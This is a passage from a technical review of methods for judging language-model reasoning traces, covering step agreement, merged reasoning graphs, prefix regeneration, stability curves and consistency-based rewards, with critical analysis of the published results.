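One test holds the answer fixed and varies only the argument for it. A language model compared the best-supported argument in each graph with a randomly chosen argument for the same answer. It was not told which was which or whether the answer was right. After adjusting for length, it preferred the best-supported argument with a probability of 0.61, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Well-supported steps therefore seem to make somewhat better explanations, at least as judged by one model.

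The other measurement compares how much correct traces resemble each other with how much wrong ones do. On questions where voting and Reasoning Consensus were both right or both wrong, traces with the correct answer shared only 0.8 percentage points more of their steps than traces with the leading wrong answer. If step agreement were a strong sign of correctness, this gap should be much larger. The gap was 8.4 points where the method corrected a wrong vote and −6.4 points where it overturned a correct one. Those differences follow almost automatically from the method, which overturns a vote when the minority's traces share more steps.

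A second merging method, CRAFT (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*), can be used to check how much of a gain depends on agreement. CRAFT takes five traces, drops steps with unusual vocabulary, and has a language model turn the rest of each trace into a graph. It then pools the graphs and removes weakly supported arrows. To score an arrow, it adds at most 1 for each trace that contains the arrow and divides the total by five. The cut-off is 0.3. An arrow from a single trace can score at most 0.2, so it is always removed, even if that trace found a correct solution that the other four missed. The model then writes a new trace from the remaining graph, one node at a time.

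CRAFT beat majority voting in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. But when Ling and colleagues ran it on a single trace, which left no agreement between traces to use, accuracy fell by at most 6.1 points and in one case rose. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on ProofWriter, a logic benchmark, voting reached 61.0%, CRAFT with five traces 87.4%, and CRAFT with one trace 85.4%. Nearly all of the improvement over voting in that case must have come from restructuring and rewriting the trace.

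Together, these results suggest only that shared steps carry a little information beyond the vote, mainly when the vote is close and a correct solution has to rely on particular facts or rules.

### What a reader gains

Merged graphs have better support as a way to inspect reasoning. In a study by Parulekar and colleagues, 18 graduate students each examined six questions, two shown as merged graphs, two as debate transcripts, and two as twelve full traces with a vote count. They had to find the main point behind the majority answer and where the dissenting traces diverged.

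| | Merged graph | Traces and vote count | Debate transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Median time per question | 3.4 min | 5.1 min | 4.4 min |
| Median effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 students preferred the graphs for future use. The graphs required significantly less effort than the traces and vote counts (p = 0.015), but the evidence that they saved time was weaker (p = 0.06). The graphs left out the full traces, so the students had less to read. The students also had to find a disagreement, which is easier than working out which side is right.

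In one example, the answer to a tax-law question depended on whether Alice was related to Bob under a rule about the children of a taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight of the twelve traces gave the wrong answer, and so did both voting and Reasoning Consensus. The two arguments in the graph used the same statute and family facts but diverged at one step. The majority's argument treated Alice as the taxpayer and Bob as her uncle, while the minority's correctly identified her as the daughter of Bob's brother. The graph reduced the disagreement to one claim that a reader could check against the statute, whereas a vote count of eight to four would not have identified that claim.

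### Scoring each step against correct traces

Reasoning Consensus weights steps to choose an answer. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead try to locate the mistake within a trace. They draw 20 traces per question, use an answer key to select those with the correct answer, and score every step by how well it matches the selected traces.

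The simpler version works from similarity alone. If $\mathcal{S}^{+}$ is the set of correct traces, the confidence of a step $t$ is

$$c(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{+}|}\sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}^{+}} \mathrm{Agg}\,\{\mathrm{sim}(t,t') : t' \in S\}$$

The similarity can be a cosine or an entailment score. Agg is either the maximum similarity within each correct trace or the mean over all of the trace's steps.

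For the chair problem, the correct traces are A and B. If similarity is 1 for the same intermediate result and 0 otherwise, and Agg is the maximum, the steps of trace C score 1, 0.5 and 0, with the 0 on the actual error. But B's valid step "63 chairs gone in all" scores 0.5 only because B is in the set of correct traces and matches itself. Without that self-match it would score 0, the same as C's error. The published algorithm does not mention removing a trace from the set before scoring it. A perfect self-match adds only 0.1 to the score when there are ten correct traces, but 0.5 when a hard question has two.

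The second version also takes into account how the steps connect. Each trace becomes a graph whose nodes are intermediate results and whose edges are the operations that produce them. The software compares each trace with each correct trace and searches for the maximum common subgraph, the largest connected piece that appears in both. An exact search would be slow, so the software starts from the ten best-matching pairs of operations and extends each match to neighbouring steps as long as an entailment model gives a score of at least 0.7.

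A step's target value $m$ is the share of correct traces whose common subgraph with this trace includes the step. Liu and colleagues then train a small neural network on 2,000 graphs to predict these values. For its predicted scores $p$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = H(p) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(p,m)$$

The cross-entropy term CE pulls the scores towards the targets, the entropy term $H$ pushes each score towards 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Once trained, the network scores a new trace without an answer key or any other samples. It does this by applying what it has learned about the kinds of steps that recur in correct solutions, so it no longer measures agreement between samples.

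The evaluation uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5. Across three models and three benchmarks, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 and was the best in seven of the nine combinations. Its weakest results were on competition mathematics.

Most of the labels for correct and wrong steps came from GPT-4o, which was given the correct answers. The scores also depend on those answers, so human judgements provide a more independent test. People identified the faulty step in 50 wrong traces from each of two models. The network had given that step the lowest score in 30 of the traces from one model and 40 from the other. On PRM800K, a set of GPT-4 solutions with human labels for each step, the best similarity version reached an AUROC of 0.82 and the network 0.66. These solutions are ordinary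 text without an explicit graph structure, so the network had less information to use.

Liu and colleagues also used the scores to help models correct themselves. They gave each model a second try at questions it had answered wrongly from MoreHopQA, where each question requires several linked facts. Showing the model its step scores, as well as telling it that its answer was wrong, raised the success rate by up to 13.5%. One question asked when a magazine's publisher was founded, and the model had used the year the magazine was founded. That step received a low score, and the model corrected it.

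However, the two forms of feedback differed in more than the scores, because only step feedback included the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to give a different answer. A version that flagged steps at random would separate the effect of the scores from the effect of reviewing the earlier reasoning. Both forms also require someone to know already that the answer is wrong.

### Do wrong traces really fragment?

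Before testing the scores, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 reasoning graphs with the correct graphs for the same questions. For each graph, they computed the average proportion covered by the subgraph it shared with the correct ones. The averages clustered near 0.8 for correct graphs and near 0.4 for wrong ones. They conclude that correct solutions follow a stable path, while wrong traces diverge and produce fragmented structures.

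The comparison doesn't establish that conclusion, because all the reference graphs were correct. It measures how much correct traces resemble each other (0.8) and how much wrong traces resemble correct ones (0.4). Showing fragmentation would also require measuring how much wrong traces resemble each other.

Suppose 10 of 20 traces copy trace A, which is correct, and the other 10 copy trace C, which is wrong. If we score traces by the steps they share with the correct traces, the A copies score 1 and the C copies score 2/3. Using the wrong traces as the reference set would reverse these scores. The traces within each group are identical, so fragmentation doesn't explain the difference.

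A low score can also come from one early mistake. If a six-step trace has an error at step 3 and every later result depends on it, only the first two steps can match a correct solution. The overlap would be 0.33 even if the reasoning used a familiar method and had no other errors. Correct graphs may also have scored higher because they were matched with themselves, as in the similarity version.

The finding is therefore circular as evidence of fragmentation, since a wrong trace has to differ from correct ones somewhere. It is still evidence that the scores can locate errors, because the differences often fall on the faulty step, and the human checks support this.

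The label-free tests show how much the network's performance depends on the answer key. The first builds the reference set from all traces, right and wrong, and the second uses only traces that reached the majority answer. These are the network's AUROC scores on MoreHopQA.

| Reference traces | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
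| Traces with the majority answer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Correct traces only | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

For two of the models, agreement with all traces barely beat chance, though it should have worked reasonably well if correct steps recurred and wrong steps scattered. Liu and colleagues explain that a step may match either the dominant correct logic or a dominant error, and that without labels one can't tell which from the score.

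Using the majority answer recovers most of the loss when the majority is usually right. For Phi-4-reasoning, about 80% of the majority traces overlapped with the correct set, and the result was almost the same as with the answer key. For Llama, the overlap was about 28%, and most of the benefit disappeared. When the majority is wrong, the steps of a correct minority trace will tend to get low scores.

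A fairer test of fragmentation would compare wrong traces with other traces that gave the same wrong answer. Reasoning Consensus makes almost exactly this comparison, and its 0.8-point gap suggests that wrong traces agree with each other nearly as much as correct ones do. Those traces came from a mix of four models answering different benchmarks, so a single model's repeated samples might behave differently. Still, the result gives little reason to treat fragmentation as a general sign of error.

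### How many methods do the samples contain?

Graphs of steps can also show whether samples split into a few distinct methods. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) treats every sampled trace for a question as a path through one graph. It merges partial traces (everything up to a given step) when their embeddings are similar enough. Reasoning Consensus merges single steps, but its graphs can also contain separate methods. For one physics question, four traces found a probability by squaring an inner product, four divided one squared length by another, and both groups got 1/3.

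At this level of detail, though, the material that all methods share can hide the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found a median word overlap of 61% in correct solutions to mathematics problems. Much of this was restated conditions, routine setup and answer formatting. Where the overlap was high, word-based and embedding-based measures were much worse at recognising different methods. Paraphrasing caused the opposite error, as small changes in notation were enough to make two versions of one method look further apart than two different methods.

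Lee and colleagues therefore group whole solutions by approach. Two solutions count as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Annotators applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them. A language model, GPT-5.2, matched the final human labels for 85% of the pairs. Whether two approaches differ is partly a matter of judgement, and traces A and B could be labelled either way.

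They then had the model group correct samples by approach for problems with at least three workable approaches. Across 16 correct samples per problem, Qwen2.5-3B used an average of 2.3 approaches and the larger Qwen2.5-7B used 2.0. After standard reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, both averages fell to about 1.8. These small models relied on a few approaches even where others would have worked, which fits the idea of a few stable routes. However, the problems were fairly easy for them, because each had to yield at least 16 correct samples.

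An average of two approaches could mean an even split, or fifteen samples on one approach and one on the other. The size of each group is therefore needed as well. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) uses 32 responses per competition problem and computes how many strategies a smaller random selection of $k$ responses would contain on average. If $n_s$ correct responses use strategy $s$, the expected number is

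$$\sum_s \left(1 - \frac{\binom{32-n_s}{k}}{\binom{32}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the selection misses strategy $s$. If 24 responses use one strategy, 6 use another and 2 use a third, a selection of eight will almost always include the first strategy. It will include the second 85% of the time and the third 44% of the time, so the expected number of strategies included is 2.3.

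The groupings are reasonably stable. When a second language model regrouped the same one- or two-sentence summaries, the two sets of groups had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Because both models used the same summaries, this figure measures only the stability of the grouping. The summaries also describe only the approach that a response finally commits to. A trace that tries algebra, abandons it and finishes with geometry counts as geometry, so the map doesn't show switches within a trace.

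Splitting into several approaches can also be useful. Lee and colleagues built equal-sized sets of solutions with the same expected quality per solution but different numbers of approaches. For all three models they tested, sets with more approaches gave better results under majority voting and other methods, probably because different approaches go wrong in different ways and so are less likely to produce the same wrong answer. This seems to conflict with the weights in Reasoning Consensus, which fall when traces reach an answer by separate routes.

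Both of these counts cover only correct solutions, so they don't show how wrong samples relate to the main approaches. *Stochastic CHAOS* calls a wrong sample a near miss if it follows the same plan as a correct one and agrees with it on most intermediate quantities. Trace C would be a near miss, since it follows A's route until it adds the 15 chairs. A model whose errors are mostly near misses has stable routes and sometimes makes mistakes along them. Errors that belong to no recurring route would be better evidence of fragmented reasoning. Either kind of error could produce the low overlap that Liu and colleagues found for wrong traces.

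## Regenerating a chain from its middle

A finished trace doesn't show how easily the model could have reasoned differently. From the same point, the model might make trace C's mistake with the lent chairs once in fifty attempts, or every time. Researchers can distinguish these cases with prefix regeneration. They cut the trace partway through, give the model the part before the cut (the prefix), and let it write the rest again.

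### How often the same answer returns

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, keep the first 75% of a trace's tokens, have the model write one new ending, and check whether the original answer returns. They call this signal prefix consistency. It requires no token probabilities, and an answer key only to test how well it works. If $a$ is the first answer, $\tilde{a}$ the regenerated one and $a^\star$ the correct one, the reproduction rates for correct and wrong answers and the gap between them are

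$$r_C = \Pr[\tilde{a} = a \mid a = a^\star], \qquad r_W = \Pr[\tilde{a} = a \mid a \neq a^\star], \qquad D = r_C - r_W$$

A wrong answer counts as reproduced only if regenerating the chain gives the same wrong answer. If trace C's answer changes from 57 to 42, both answers are wrong, but 57 was not reproduced.

Iwase and colleagues drew 128 traces per problem (64 for Ministral3-14B) from five open reasoning models. The problems came from FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of 100 science questions, and from three mathematics competitions with about 30 problems each. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers that returned, in that order.

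| Model | FrontierScience-Olympiad | HMMT Feb 2026 | AIME 2025 | Brumo 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 83.8 / 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 75.6 / 15.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 81.2 / 54.7 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 | 74.5 / 32.0 | 77.3 / 26.1 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

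Correct answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. This is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' graph overlaps that wrong reasoning is less stable, because it compares each trace with its own new ending, not with a set of correct traces. The gap varies a lot, though. Most wrong answers to the science questions did not return, while GPT-OSS-120B repeated more than half of its wrong answers on two of the mathematics competitions. Iwase and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors may be consistent miscalculations and that scientific errors may be diffuse gaps in knowledge, but they have not tested this.

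Correct answers recurred less often after regeneration on problems that the model usually got wrong, while the recurrence rate for wrong answers depended only weakly on difficulty. The gap between the two rates is therefore smallest on the hardest problems, where voting is least reliable.

To measure how well the signal separates correct from wrong traces, Iwase and colleagues use AUROC, comparing each correct trace with the wrong ones for the same problem and counting ties as half. A single regeneration gives only a yes or a no, so there are many ties. The correct trace wins outright if its answer returns and the wrong trace's answer does not, which gives

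$$\text{AUROC} = r_C(1-r_W) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r_C r_W + (1-r_C)(1-r_W)\right] = \frac{1+D}{2}$$

For GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, the gap of 43.7 points corresponds to an AUROC of 0.719, while the best competing signal reached 0.570. The competing signals included P(True), the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is right, and DeepConf, a family of scores based on how strongly the token probabilities favour a few candidates. For Ministral3-14B, the DeepConf scores had AUROCs below 0.5 on every benchmark, so they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

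Prefix consistency was the best predictor in 15 of the 20 combinations. Three of the five exceptions involved Nemotron2-9B, including the weakest result, an AUROC of 0.537 on the science questions, where P(True) reached 0.620. Part of that weakness came from the grading, in which each model judged whether two differently written answers were equivalent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made these judgments instead, the AUROC rose to 0.603. P(True) also rose, to 0.646, and remained higher.

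### Giving stable answers more weight

Iwase and colleagues then use the signal to weight a vote. They pair each trace with its regenerated ending. If both give the same answer, that answer receives a weight of 1. If they differ, each answer receives a smaller weight, which is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 in the three versions they tested. The 1/2 version is the same as a majority vote over all the original and regenerated answers, so only the 1/4 and 1/8 versions give extra weight to answers that reappear after regeneration.

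The method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting to reach a target accuracy, and 21 times fewer in the best case. These figures depend heavily on the target, which was set 99% of the way from the accuracy of a single trace to the level where majority voting stops improving. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, those two levels were 33.8% and 50.0%. Majority voting used 107,000 tokens per problem to cover 90% of that distance and 2.5 million to cover 99%. The version of the method with a weight of 1/4 used 52% as many tokens as majority voting to cover 90% and 6% as many to cover 99%. Most of the reported token saving therefore comes from the last 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

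The benefit looks smaller when the methods use the same number of tokens. With a million tokens per problem on the science questions, the version with a weight of 1/8 raised accuracy from 49.5% to 50.8% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 14.1% to 17.4% for Ministral3-14B. Regeneration can also waste tokens when a model is already nearly always right. Nemotron3-30B answered 90% of AIME problems correctly with a single trace, and the version with a weight of 1/4 needed 44% more tokens than majority voting to reach the 99% target. Stopping as soon as one answer was clearly ahead would have cut tokens by 79%.

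### When a minority answer can win

Iwase and colleagues prove that weighting can sometimes select the correct answer even when it is not the most common one. Their proof uses a question with two possible answers, one correct and one wrong.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that a first answer is correct. A pair that disagrees gives equal weight to both answers, so it has no effect on the result. Only matching pairs count. A share $\pi r_C$ of all pairs gives the correct answer twice, and a share $(1-\pi) r_W$ gives the wrong answer twice. With enough pairs, the correct answer wins if

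$$\pi r_C > (1-\pi)\, r_W, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

If $r_C$ is greater than $r_W$, this threshold is below the 50% that majority voting needs. With $r_C$ at 66.0% and $r_W$ at 22.3%, weighted voting would succeed once single-sample accuracy passed 22.3/88.3, or about 25%. These rates only illustrate the formula, because they are averages over many problems, most with more than two possible answers.

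Suppose accuracy is 30% across 1,000 pairs. Of the 300 correct first answers, 198 return, and of the 700 wrong ones, 156 return. The correct answer therefore wins, although it would have lost a majority vote by 700 to 300.

But with only two options, a regenerated answer that differs from a wrong first answer must be correct. The other 544 wrong traces would then all lead to correct answers, raising accuracy from 30% to 74%. In the experiments, regenerated answers were instead about as accurate as first answers, and in four of the five combinations with a statistically significant difference, they were less accurate.

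If regeneration leaves accuracy unchanged, equal numbers of answers must switch in each direction:

$$\pi(1-r_C) = (1-\pi)(1-r_W)$$

When $r_C$ is greater than $r_W$, this can hold only if $\pi$ is above one half, in which case majority voting already succeeds. The theorem is valid, but with two possible answers it gives an advantage only if rewriting the end of a trace makes the model more accurate.

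When there are several wrong answers, weighting can help without any such improvement, because a wrong trace can switch to a different wrong answer. Suppose 25% of first answers are correct, 30% give the most common wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. Suppose also that regeneration reproduces the correct answer 66.0% of the time and the most common wrong answer 22.3% of the time, and that each gains as many regenerated answers as it loses. The totals for 1,000 pairs are as follows.

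| | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 250 | 300 |
| Matching pairs | 165 | 67 |
| Appearances in pairs that disagree | 170 | 466 |
| Total if those appearances count 1/2 | 250 | 300 |
| Total if those appearances count 1/8 | 186 | 125 |

The correct answer loses in the first total, which is a pooled majority vote, and wins in the second. This reversal requires the correct answer to be much more stable than its strongest competitor, which is a stricter condition than being more stable than wrong answers on average.

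### Wrong answers that are also stable

That condition often fails. GPT-OSS-120B gave both correct and wrong answers to 73 of the science questions, and the correct answer produced more matching pairs than every wrong answer on 64% of them. For Nemotron2-9B, the correct answer did so on only 36% of such questions.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, look at the same problem in more detail by cutting a trace at many points. If the full trace ends in answer $y$, the stability of its prefix $c_{<t}$ is the share of $N$ new endings that also reach $y$:

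$$\text{stable}_N(c_{<t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(y^{(n)} = y\right)$$

Plotting this against the position of the cut gives a stability curve. The curve's expected value at an empty prefix is the share of all samples that give the answer $y$. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, for traces that end correctly, the chance of reaching the correct answer cannot fall on average as the prefix grows. Their proof also applies to traces that end in any given wrong answer and their chance of reaching that answer. Correct and incorrect traces should therefore both become more stable towards the end, but how early this happens could distinguish them.

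Bachmann and colleagues found that correct answers are not always more stable than wrong ones, and they conclude that models can settle on a wrong answer very early. Their published curves cover two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with one AIME question each. These examples show that a stable answer can be wrong, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The finding is compatible with the results for prefix consistency, which are averages. Many wrong answers can be stable even if correct answers return more often on average, and Iwase and colleagues warn that the method loses its advantage when wrong answers are stable. On AIME, 61.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers returned. If every problem had the average rates, a correct trace and a wrong trace would receive the same score about 61% of the time, nearly always because both answers had returned. The results would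 conflict if stability curves for the same models, averaged over many problems, showed no gap between correct and wrong answers. The models also differ, since Iwase and colleagues tested only models trained for long reasoning, which the two Qwen2.5 models are not.

Such a comparison would require a lot of computation. Bachmann and colleagues generate 128 new endings at each cut, so a curve with 15 points takes about as many tokens as 960 complete traces. Prefix consistency adds roughly a quarter to a half of the tokens in one trace.

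The curves for individual traces also show why a single cut can mislead. Across six models on AIME 2024, between 36% and 62% of correct traces contained a passage, one-twentieth of the text, that raised the chance of the correct answer by at least 40 percentage points. The same trace would look unreliable or solid depending on whether the cut came just before or just after that passage.

But some correct traces should get a low score. In 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chance of reaching the right answer was still below 5% shortly before the end. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all such cases to guessing. In one example, the model answered 80, which was correct but unrelated to its earlier calculations. Regenerating the last quarter of such a trace would rarely reproduce the answer.

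### What the prefix has already settled

An answer may also return simply because the prefix contains it. Each trace in the chair problem has three steps and an answer line. If we keep all three steps, the model only has to copy the result of the last one. All three answers would then return, including the wrong 57.

Longer traces can have the same problem. Iwase and colleagues count the 75% over the model's whole output, including the final answer, so the prefix can contain more than 75% of the reasoning. Models also tend to keep writing after they have found an answer. Iwase and colleagues cite earlier work which found that long-reasoning models reached the correct answer in their first solution in over 92% of cases, while later solutions took up about 40% of the tokens. In a trace like that, a cut at 75% comes after the answer, and the test measures only whether the model changes its answer.

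Iwase and colleagues moved the cut for GPT-OSS-20B, which gives some idea of how much the prefix contributes. The table again gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers that returned.

| Share of the trace kept | AIME 2025 | FrontierScience-Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 87.8 / 42.6 | 55.4 / 14.0 |
| 50% | 78.6 / 28.6 | 48.1 / 8.6 |
| 25% | 73.0 / 17.1 | 45.0 / 5.9 |

Wrong answers to both sets of questions returned more than twice as often with the longest prefix as with the shortest, so much of their apparent stability must come from text in the middle of the trace. Cutting the trace later isn't better at exposing errors. On AIME, the gap between the return rates of correct and wrong answers was 45 points with 75% of the trace kept and 56 points with 25% kept. On the science questions, it hardly changed.

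Correct and wrong answers would still differ in how often they recur even if we kept none of the original chain. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 40% of samples and each of six wrong answers in 10%. A second, independent sample then matches the first 40% of the time if the first is correct and 10% of the time if it is wrong, a gap of 30 points with no prefix. The published gaps therefore reflect both how common an answer is among the samples, which majority voting already uses, and how firmly the prefix leads to it.

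With enough samples, the weighted vote without a prefix would choose the same answer as majority voting, because each answer's total would depend only on how common it was. We can therefore measure what the prefix adds by comparing the two methods once majority voting has almost stopped improving. At 5 million tokens per problem, a weight of 1/4 raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME from 90.0% to 93.0%, or about one more problem out of 30. Nemotron3-30B went from 49.0% to 50.4% on the science questions, and Nemotron2-9B did not improve. By this test, the prefix carries only a little extra information about correctness.

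A cleaner experiment would separate the traces that state their answer before the cut from those that don't, and compute both reproduction rates for each group. If the gap arises because correct traces tend to state their answers earlier, it should shrink within each group. If it persists among traces that have not yet stated an answer, the reasoning itself must be influencing the model's answer. This experiment would not identify which sentence matters. To test whether a particular sentence causes the answer, researchers regenerate the trace with that sentence removed or changed.

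The method also requires a visible trace that the model can continue from any point. Many commercial systems hide their traces or show only a summary.

### Regenerating one step at a time

The answer is not the only thing that can return. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, apply regeneration to individual steps. Their aim is to find out whether models sound as confident as they are, which is what "faithful" means in their title. For each step $s_i$, they give the model the question and all the earlier steps, and sample $k = 10$ continuations of up to 200 tokens. A judge then decides whether each continuation $u_j$ agrees with the original step:

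$$C_S(s_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left(u_j \text{ agrees with } s_i\right)$$

Regenerating a chain from its middle is a way to measure step agreement that avoids much of the difficulty of aligning separate traces, because every continuation starts where the original step did.

In principle the score can locate a mistake. If we cut trace C after "42 left after the hall" and nine of ten continuations subtract the 15 chairs, the step "42 + 15 = 57" scores 0.1. But if the model reliably adds whenever it reads "lend", the same step scores close to 1. The answer line after it would score close to 1 in either case, because the prefix already contains 57. Each step's score measures only how often the model would repeat that step given everything before it, including any errors.

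A low score need not indicate an error either. After "48 chairs in the hall", the model might calculate the number of chairs that remain, as in trace A, or the total number that have gone, as in trace B. If it does each half the time, both steps could score about 0.5, although both are valid. The scores depend on whether the judge requires the same claim or only a compatible one.

The procedure takes a lot of compute, so Gani and colleagues score at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and last and spacing the others evenly. Even so, one trace can require up to 40,000 new tokens and 200 judgements. Median trace lengths for two reasoning-tuned models in the same study ranged from 7,300 to 9,900 tokens, so scoring a trace can take several times as many tokens as writing it.

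To check the limit of 20, they scored up to 100 steps per trace and then repeatedly picked 20 at random. The dataset-wide averages barely changed, but this doesn't show that 20 steps are enough to judge a single trace. If one of 100 steps is faulty, and it isn't the first or last, a sample of 20 that always includes the first and last steps has only an 18% chance of including the faulty one.

The averages also have little to do with accuracy. The table shows both for two reasoning models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

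| Questions | DeepSeek-R1-8B accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-8B step score | QwQ-32B accuracy | QwQ-32B step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 62.8% | 0.73 | 86.9% | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 76.2% | 0.75 | 82.3% | 0.81 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 63.9% | 0.61 | 65.3% | 0.81 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 40.4% | 0.66 | 46.7% | 0.70 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 6.3% | 0.65 | 11.2% | 0.70 |

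A model can evidently reproduce most of its steps while getting nearly every answer wrong. QwQ-32B's accuracy is 76 percentage points lower on HLE than on AIME, but its step score drops only from 0.79 to 0.70. DeepSeek-R1-8B has a higher step score on HLE than on MuSR, even though it is about ten times as accurate on MuSR.

One likely reason is that most steps in any trace follow easily from the text before them. If 19 steps score 0.8 and one faulty step scores 0.1, the average is 0.77, barely lower than for a trace with no faulty step. The lowest score might be a better sign of a faulty step than the mean. The reported figures also compare whole benchmarks, so correct traces could still score higher than wrong ones for the same question. Iwase and colleagues make that same-question comparison with answers.

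The step score is also not interchangeable with other measures of a model's confidence. Gani and colleagues compared several such measures with how confident the wording of each trace sounded. The rank correlation across traces was 0.63 for DeepConf and 0.10 for the step score. They advise against relying on any single measure, because the measures can differ considerably for the same trace.

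## Tracking which answer each step favours, and training on it

Regenerating a trace from many points requires generating a lot of text. It takes less computation to see which answer a trace favours by stopping after each step and measuring the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in a method called CoVo, described in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. They used CoVo to tell correct traces from wrong ones, and then as a reward for training models without an answer key.

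### How far each step is from each answer

CoVo draws several samples for a question and collects all the different answers they give. It then divides each trace into steps, for example at line breaks. State $s_i$ is the question followed by the first $i$ steps, so state 0 contains only the question. The distance from a state to an answer $y$ is

$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi\left(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j}\right)$$

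where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives each of those tokens. A distance near 0 means that the model would almost certainly give that answer next. The model only has to read existing text, which is much faster than writing. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, a 7-billion-parameter model read 3,548 tokens a second and wrote 87.

Each state favours the answer nearest to it. For a trace with $T$ states, consistency is the share of states that favour the trace's own answer, and volatility is the position of the last state that favours a rival:

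$$\text{Con} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\left(s_i \text{ favours own answer}\right), \qquad \text{Vol} = \frac{1}{T}\max\{i : s_i \text{ favours a rival}\}$$

Here is an example with five states.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured answer | Rival | Own | Rival | Own | Own |

Three of the five states favour the trace's own answer, so consistency is 0.6. The last state that favours a rival answer is state 2, so volatility is 2/5, or 0.4. The paper's pseudocode instead records the last state that favours the trace's own answer, which would make volatility 0.8. This is probably a misprint, but it matters to anyone reproducing the method.

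Zhang and colleagues found that correct traces approached their answers earlier and wavered less. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correct traces had an average consistency of 0.82 and an average volatility of 0.31, while wrong traces had an average consistency of 0.24 and an average volatility of 0.82. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, average volatility was 0.27 for correct traces and 0.82 for wrong ones.

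These gaps are large, but they may partly reflect how probable each answer was under the model from the start. State 0 is the same for every trace of a question, so it favours the same answer in each. In the chair problem, each trace has three steps, and its last state contains only the first two. If 27 is the most probable answer at every state, traces A and B have a consistency of 1 and C has a consistency of 0, although C's mistake comes only in the third step. If the word "lend" reliably leads the model to add, 57 may be the most probable answer throughout, and then C scores 1 and A scores 0. Comparing correct minority answers with popular wrong ones would show how much the measure adds to a vote count.

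### Agreement between layers

An earlier method looked for agreement inside the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last one determines the next token. In 2024, Xie, Guo and colleagues, in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, applied the model's final decoding stage to every layer, which shows the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. With $L$ layers and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ as the answer decoded from layer $\ell$, their measure is

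$$\text{internal consistency} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\right)$$

They tested Llama-2 and Mistral models on true-or-false questions. Some layers were strongly biased towards one answer. On one benchmark, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the context. They therefore first balanced each layer's predictions between the two answers.

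Wrong traces typically had lower agreement between layers. Weighting each of 40 samples by its layer agreement improved accuracy by 1.8% to 4.9%, depending on the model. But layer agreement was lower when models wrote a chain of thought than when they answered directly, even though the chain of thought made answers more accurate. The measure can therefore help rank traces produced the same way, but high agreement doesn't show that a model has reasoned well.

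### From a measure to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several samples, a rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the samples with higher rewards more likely. The reward normally depends on whether the answer matches an answer key. CoVo bases the reward on consistency and volatility instead.

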